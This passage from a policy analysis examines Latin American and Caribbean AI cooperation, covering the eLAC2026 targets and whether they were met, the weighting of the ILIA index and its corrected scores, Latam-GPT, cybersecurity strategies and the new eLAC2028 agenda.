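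The same institutions have also done much of the work on both the agenda and the summits. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) lists Chile's science ministry, Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and AGESIC as the eLAC group's coordinators. The science ministry also officially hosted the 2023 AI meeting, and AGESIC co-organised the Montevideo summit.

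Defenders of the two tracks can cite that overlap as an advantage, because officials who sit in both groups can keep their work from conflicting. The eLAC group's plan for 2024 included workshops in coordination with other bodies, especially on applying UNESCO's ethical principles. The institutions also have different strengths. UNESCO has a recommendation on AI ethics adopted by its member states, CAF can provide finance, and ECLAC collects comparable data and works on productivity. Only eLAC addresses AI together with the connectivity, cybersecurity and data protection that AI depends on.

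On balance, the eLAC agenda and the regional AI summits cover complementary subjects but duplicate administrative work. A joint progress report would avoid much of this duplication without merging the two tracks, but neither the eLAC2026 text nor the Montevideo declaration provides for one.

The number of tracks is still growing. On 3 November 2026, ministers from the Ibero-American community, which includes Spain and Portugal, launched an alliance for AI. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reported broad agreement, though Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves. Paraguay had taken part in both the Montevideo summit and the eLAC2026 conference, so taking part in one forum does not reliably predict a government's position in another.

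### What cooperation produced in 2025 and 2026

The eLAC working group on AI predates eLAC2026. Its mandate was due to end with the ministerial conference of November 2024, but Llinás Vargas still listed an AI group in April 2026, so governments or ECLAC must have continued or re-created it. In March 2024 the group had planned to refine the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), which CENIA produces with ECLAC, to map uses of AI in the public sector, and to develop a tool to check whether a public body met the minimum conditions for using AI.

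The clearest product since then is the guide for public bodies, though it is doubtful how much credit the group deserves. Llinás Vargas presented the guide under the group's heading, but Clavijo (2026), in *Guía de implementación de proyectos de inteligencia artificial en el sector público*, credits ECLAC's digital transformation lab and a project funded by Germany's development ministry. Clavijo wrote it as an ECLAC consultant and the views are the author's own, so governments have not agreed to its contents.

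The guide does resemble the tool the group had planned. Its checklist covers whether officials have defined the problem, assigned responsibilities, established a legal basis for using the data, mapped the risks and set criteria for stopping. Later steps deal with monitoring a system after launch, when changes in the data can make it less accurate. The guide would be better evidence for objective 11 if public bodies reported using it and dropping or correcting projects as a result.

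Latam-GPT, a language model for the region, is a more tangible result. CENIA led the project, institutions in several other countries contributed, and CAF helped to fund it. The team collected more than eight terabytes of text and built the model by training Meta's open model Llama 3.1 further on regional data. Latam-GPT has 70 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training. Chile presented the first version in February 2026.

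The project fits the Cartagena promise on Spanish and Portuguese models, as well as objectives 13 and 15 of the agenda. CENIA was already working on the model before governments adopted eLAC2026, so neither the agenda nor the summits did much to start it. The project also provides only partial "digital sovereignty". Institutions in the region chose the additional data and gained experience training a large model, but they started from a model that a US company had designed.

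Heads of state and government addressed AI at the March 2026 summit of the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC), a political forum for the whole region. In paragraph 23 of CELAC's *Declaración de Bogotá* (2026), they supported a multilateral framework for new technologies and compatible, ethical and safe approaches to them. They agreed to deepen their dialogue on infrastructure, skills and connectivity, and expressed interest in more cooperation on data. The paragraph doesn't mention eLAC or the AI summits.

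No government recorded a reservation about the AI paragraph, although eleven dissociated themselves from the one on the US embargo against Cuba. The region's governments can evidently still agree on AI, at least in general terms. They had to give up little to do so, since the paragraph makes AI policy subject to national priorities, national law and each member's circumstances.

The Santo Domingo products are more specific, but their 12-month period runs to mid-2027, so it is too early to judge them. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in Latin America, told SciDev.Net that the test was how many countries turned the commitments into public policies, rather than how many documents they produced. Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the work on disinformation but noted that the agreement did not contain the word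 "sovereignty". In Montevideo, ministers had described their road map as a way to strengthen digital sovereignty.

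## Whether the targets were met and what replaced the agenda

Governments missed the one target in eLAC2026 that concerns AI. They had wanted six countries to rank as pioneers in ILIA by 2026, and the edition of October 2026 has three, as many as in 2023. They almost certainly missed the 5G target as well. The result for cybersecurity strategies is still open. The ten targets in ECLAC's text of the agenda are:

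| Measure | Baseline | Target for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population covered by 5G | 36% (2023) | 72% |
| Households with fixed broadband | 66% (2023) | 70% |
| Average fixed download speed | 85 Mbps (2024) | 100 Mbps |
| Average mobile download speed | 28 Mbps (2024) | 33 Mbps |
| Countries rising in the UN's e-government ranking | 13 (2022–2024) | 20 |
| Companies that take orders online | 50% (2023) | 52% |
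| Population with basic digital skills | 45% (2022) | 50% |
| Population with advanced digital skills | 14% (2022) | 20% |
| Countries with a national cybersecurity strategy | 17 of 33 (2023) | 30 |
| Pioneer countries in ILIA | 3 (2023) | 6 |

Some of these targets required only small gains, such as a rise of two percentage points in the share of companies taking orders online. The AI and cybersecurity targets were much steeper. Governments had to double the number of AI pioneers and increase the number of cybersecurity strategies by about three-quarters.

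TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) gives average 5G coverage of 28% across 20 countries. This can't be compared directly with the 36% baseline, which is an average of only eight countries. All eight are among the 20, so a rough check against the 72% target is still possible. If 28% is a simple average across countries, the coverage figures for all 20 add up to about 560. The eight would need a total of 576 to average 72%, so they would have fallen short even if the other twelve had no 5G coverage.

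### Still three pioneers

Chile, Brazil and Uruguay are the pioneers in the 2026 Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA), according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026). The same three countries led in 2024 and 2025. ILIA scores each country out of 100, and *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) classes countries above 60 as pioneers, those between 35 and 60 as adopters and those below 35 as explorers.

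The 2026 scores below come from Acento's *Chile, Brasil y Uruguay lideran América Latina y Caribe en inteligencia artificial* (2026). There are two sets of scores for 2024 because a companion volume on method, *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026), corrected errors in the first set.

| Country | 2024, as published | 2024, corrected | 2026 | Points short of 60 |
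|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 73.1 | 70.2 | 71.4 | – |
| Brazil | 69.3 | 64.3 | 68.4 | – |
| Uruguay | 65.0 | 61.2 | 67.0 | – |
| Colombia | 52.6 | 49.5 | 56.8 | 3.2 |
| Costa Rica | 43.6 | 41.1 | 56.0 | 4.0 |
| Argentina | 55.8 | 52.6 | 55.6 | 4.4 |
| Peru | 45.5 | 43.3 | 52.7 | 7.3 |
| Mexico | 51.4 | 48.1 | 52.0 | 8.0 |
| Ecuador | 34.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 | 8.2 |

The easiest way to reach six pioneers was for Colombia, Costa Rica and Argentina all to cross the threshold. Colombia came closest, but it gained only one point between 2025 and 2026, according to *Colombia se mantiene cuarta en adopción de inteligencia artificial en la región* (Salazar Gaitán, 2026).

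The errors in the 2024 scores came from manual work in spreadsheets. In one case the cells had shifted, so the calculation divided Colombia's number of "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) by Chile's population. The corrections lowered all 19 countries' scores. Brazil lost five points, more than any of the three nearest candidates still needed in 2026. The corrections also showed that the target had been harder to meet than it looked. Argentina, the nearest candidate in 2024, had seemed to need about four points but actually needed more than seven.

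Scores below the pioneer threshold have changed considerably, which a count of pioneers does not show. Costa Rica has gained about 15 points on its corrected 2024 score and Ecuador about 20. Changes in method may explain part of these gains, since the 2025 edition added 28 sub-indicators and the 2026 edition added the affordability of paid generative AI tools. But Soto and colleagues found rapid improvement in both countries in 2025, with Ecuador making more data available and Costa Rica gaining AI professionals at close to the global pace.

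The index has also grown, from 12 countries in the first edition, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index* (2023), to 20 by 2026. The strongest of the eight newcomers, the Dominican Republic, scored 45.1, too low to qualify as a pioneer. Thirteen of the region's 33 countries, mostly small Caribbean states, are still not in the index, so they cannot become pioneers.

### How a country could become a pioneer without new safeguards

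In the 2025 edition of ILIA, 40% of the score comes from enabling factors (infrastructure, data and skills), 35% from research, development and adoption, and 25% from governance. Regulation is 30% of the governance dimension, and rules on AI are only 10% of regulation. AI regulation therefore accounts for 0.75 points out of 100 (0.25 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.0075).

The same multiplication gives the most that a country can earn from other parts of the index:

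| Part of the index | Maximum points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Research | 14 |
| Connectivity | 9 |
| National AI strategy | 6.25 |
| Computing capacity | 4.5 |
| Ethics and sustainability | 3.75 |
| Personal data regulation | 1.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.5 |
| AI regulation | 0.75 |

A national strategy can earn a country about eight times as many points as AI regulation. AI regulation had twice the weight in the 2024 edition, but the change may be smaller than it looks because the 2025 edition added a separate indicator for rules on personal data.

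Colombia's score shows how these weights affect the target. If Colombia gained five points in enabling factors and five in research, development and adoption, its total would rise by 2 + 1.75 = 3.75 points, from 56.8 to 60.55. That would make it a pioneer without passing a law, setting up a regulator or auditing any AI systems. If it instead went from nothing to full marks on AI regulation, its total would rise to 57.55 and it would remain an adopter. These totals are approximate because they apply the 2025 weights to a 2026 score, but only a large change in the weights would reverse the result.

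A country could score zero on governance and still become a pioneer if it scored just over 80 in both of the other dimensions. Peru, by contrast, has had a binding AI regulation since January 2026 but is still more than seven points short of pioneer status.

The scores are also partly relative. For most sub-indicators, a country's score is its value minus the lowest value, divided by the gap between the highest and lowest values. If the values run from 0 to 100, a country with a value of 40 scores 40. If the leader's value then doubles to 200, that country's score falls to 20, even though its own value hasn't changed. A government can therefore improve its infrastructure and still move away from the threshold.

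Missing data are another problem, and they affect the indicators that come closest to safeguards. Soto and colleagues estimated some of the missing scores statistically. For data protection and privacy, they used whether a country takes part in the ISO, the international standards body, and whether it has a data protection law and an institution to enforce it. They took a similar approach for *seguridad*, accuracy and reliability, adding cybersecurity measures. These are sensible predictors, but a country can have all of them and still do little to check its AI systems.

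ILIA measures how developed a country's AI sector is, and for that purpose it's reasonable to give networks and researchers more weight than rules. Soto and colleagues recommend adding measures of how well people use AI, including governance practices and whether a system's decisions can be traced and explained. But they also warn in their introduction that the region's regulatory debates "may inadvertently hinder technological development". It was a mistake to make such a ranking the agenda's only AI target, because objective 10 calls for guidelines and regulations. A count of countries with AI rules in force and a body to supervise them would have been a more direct test.

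### ECLAC's part in the index

ECLAC helps produce ILIA, the index used to assess ECLAC's own agenda. It prepared the 2026 edition with CENIA, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026). In the foreword to the previous edition, ECLAC's executive secretary, José Manuel Salazar-Xirinachs, called ILIA "a key tool for tracking progress" towards eLAC2026 and other agendas.

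CENIA is also in an awkward position, because Chile has come first in all four editions of the index and chaired the agenda from 2024. The index has an advisory committee of 70 people from 18 countries, who had ten days to comment on the 2025 draft. This is a useful check, but some members work for the governments of countries the index scores, including Virginia Pardo, who chaired the eLAC process until the Santiago conference.

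There is no sign that these ties produced a flattering result. The index shows that governments missed the target, and its producers published corrections that lowered Chile's score by nearly three points. An outside audit of the scores would still be useful, particularly if governments use ILIA as a target again.

### Cybersecurity strategies and data protection laws

The cybersecurity target was very ambitious. It was for 30 countries to have a national strategy, up from 17 in 2023, so 13 of the 16 countries without one had to adopt one within about three years.

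A count of strategies published since 2023 would overstate progress if it included new versions from countries that already had one. Peru's strategy of November 2026, for example, counts toward the required 13 only if Peru was not among the original 17. ILIA can't show whether the target was met either, because it scores cybersecurity measures rather than counting strategies, and it leaves out 13 countries. That would require a new count of all 33 countries, made in the same way as the one for 2023.

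The number of new strategies is most likely to appear in ECLAC's follow-up report, *Estado de la transformación digital en América Latina y el Caribe*. According to 24 Horas, it is one of five documents that ECLAC presented at the São Paulo conference. Its subtitle describes it as a follow-up to eLAC2026 and a basis for eLAC2028. Until that number is clear, we can't say whether governments met this target.

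Even 30 strategies would be little evidence of security, because governments may not fund or use them. Judging by national AI strategies, a lack of funding may be common. TeleSemana reports that 17 of the 20 countries in ILIA 2026 (85%) have an AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also names these two. Chile and Uruguay are therefore pioneers without a funded AI strategy, while Colombia has a funded one but is not a pioneer. *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA* (Corvalán, 2026) reports the 2026 index's own warning that strategies are advancing faster than their funding.

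A better cybersecurity target could draw on ILIA's sub-indicators, which cover legal, technical and organisational measures, training and cooperation. A strategy falls mainly under organisational measures, so a government could have a strategy and still lack a team able to respond to an attack.

Data protection has no target, and the difficulty of measuring it is a weak excuse. The 2025 index already had separate sub-indicators for whether a country has a data protection law and whether it has an institution to enforce it. Governments could have set a target for the number of countries with both, and the sub-indicators would also have shown how many had a law but nobody to enforce it. Governments would have needed data for countries outside the index, but they faced the same task with cybersecurity strategies.

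### São Paulo and eLAC2028

The tenth ministerial conference met in São Paulo on 1 and 2 December 2026 and adopted eLAC2028 at its close. Rodríguez reports that Brazil took over the chair. The new plan adds AI to the agenda's title, which is now the Digital and Artificial Intelligence Agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean. It has 36 objectives, two fewer than eLAC2026, but the difference does not show how many commitments governments dropped, because they could also have merged, divided or rewritten objectives.

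The clearest change is the greater prominence of digital sovereignty. The term appeared only in objective 19 of eLAC2026. Sociedad Noticias' *CEPAL reunirá a países de América Latina y el Caribe en Brasil* (2026) listed it among the conference's themes a few days before the opening, and TeleSemana's *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028* (2026) called it the regional priority in its headline.

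Llinás Vargas told the news agency EFE that sovereignty means countries can make informed decisions when they buy technology and can avoid depending on one supplier. He wanted the region to have several technology partners and some say over the data in the data centres it hosts. He did not think Latin America had to be present at every stage of AI production. It could concentrate on applications for sectors such as farming, and use its cheap, clean energy to attract data centres.

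This version of sovereignty is more realistic than self-sufficiency. Brazil has 92% of the region's capacity in graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing, and TeleSemana reports that Germany has 29 times as much capacity as Brazil. Llinás Vargas also proposed joint computing networks. Most countries would then rely on Brazil for part of their computing, which may be better than relying on a single foreign company, depending on the terms of access.

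Sovereignty can help with safety, though only indirectly. A government with several possible suppliers can more easily insist on test results or an audit before it buys a system. But a locally owned model can be as biased or insecure as an imported one, and a government that has invested in a national model may be reluctant to restrict it.

It can also change what governments want from regulation. ILIA 2026 found that the lack of specific rules on text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large collections of material, makes it harder to train models in the region. Latam-GPT's developers had to rely on agreements with text owners, which limited how much text they could use. A law permitting this mining would help local developers, and it could count as AI regulation without protecting anyone from a harmful system.

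There is much less evidence about AI governance in eLAC2028. 24 Horas describes the 36 objectives as improving the capabilities and conditions needed to build AI infrastructure, and as addressing the economic and social changes that AI brings. It does not mention guidelines, regulation, cybersecurity, numerical targets or the protection of personal data. Judging by their titles, the five documents that ECLAC presented deal with capturing the value of AI, its adoption by companies, high-performance computing, digital skills and the follow-up to eLAC2026, and none is mainly about AI safeguards.

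A news story and a list of titles are weak evidence that governments abandoned objective 10 or the objectives on cybersecurity and data, since an agenda with 36 objectives could include all of them. The infrastructure and adoption aims of eLAC2026 (objectives 3, 11 and 14) have clearly continued in some form, and the sovereignty clause of objective 19 has become a main theme. For the rest, the wording of the adopted text will matter more than the number of objectives. If "establish guidelines and regulations" has become "promote" or "encourage", governments have weakened the commitment even if the objective's title is the same.
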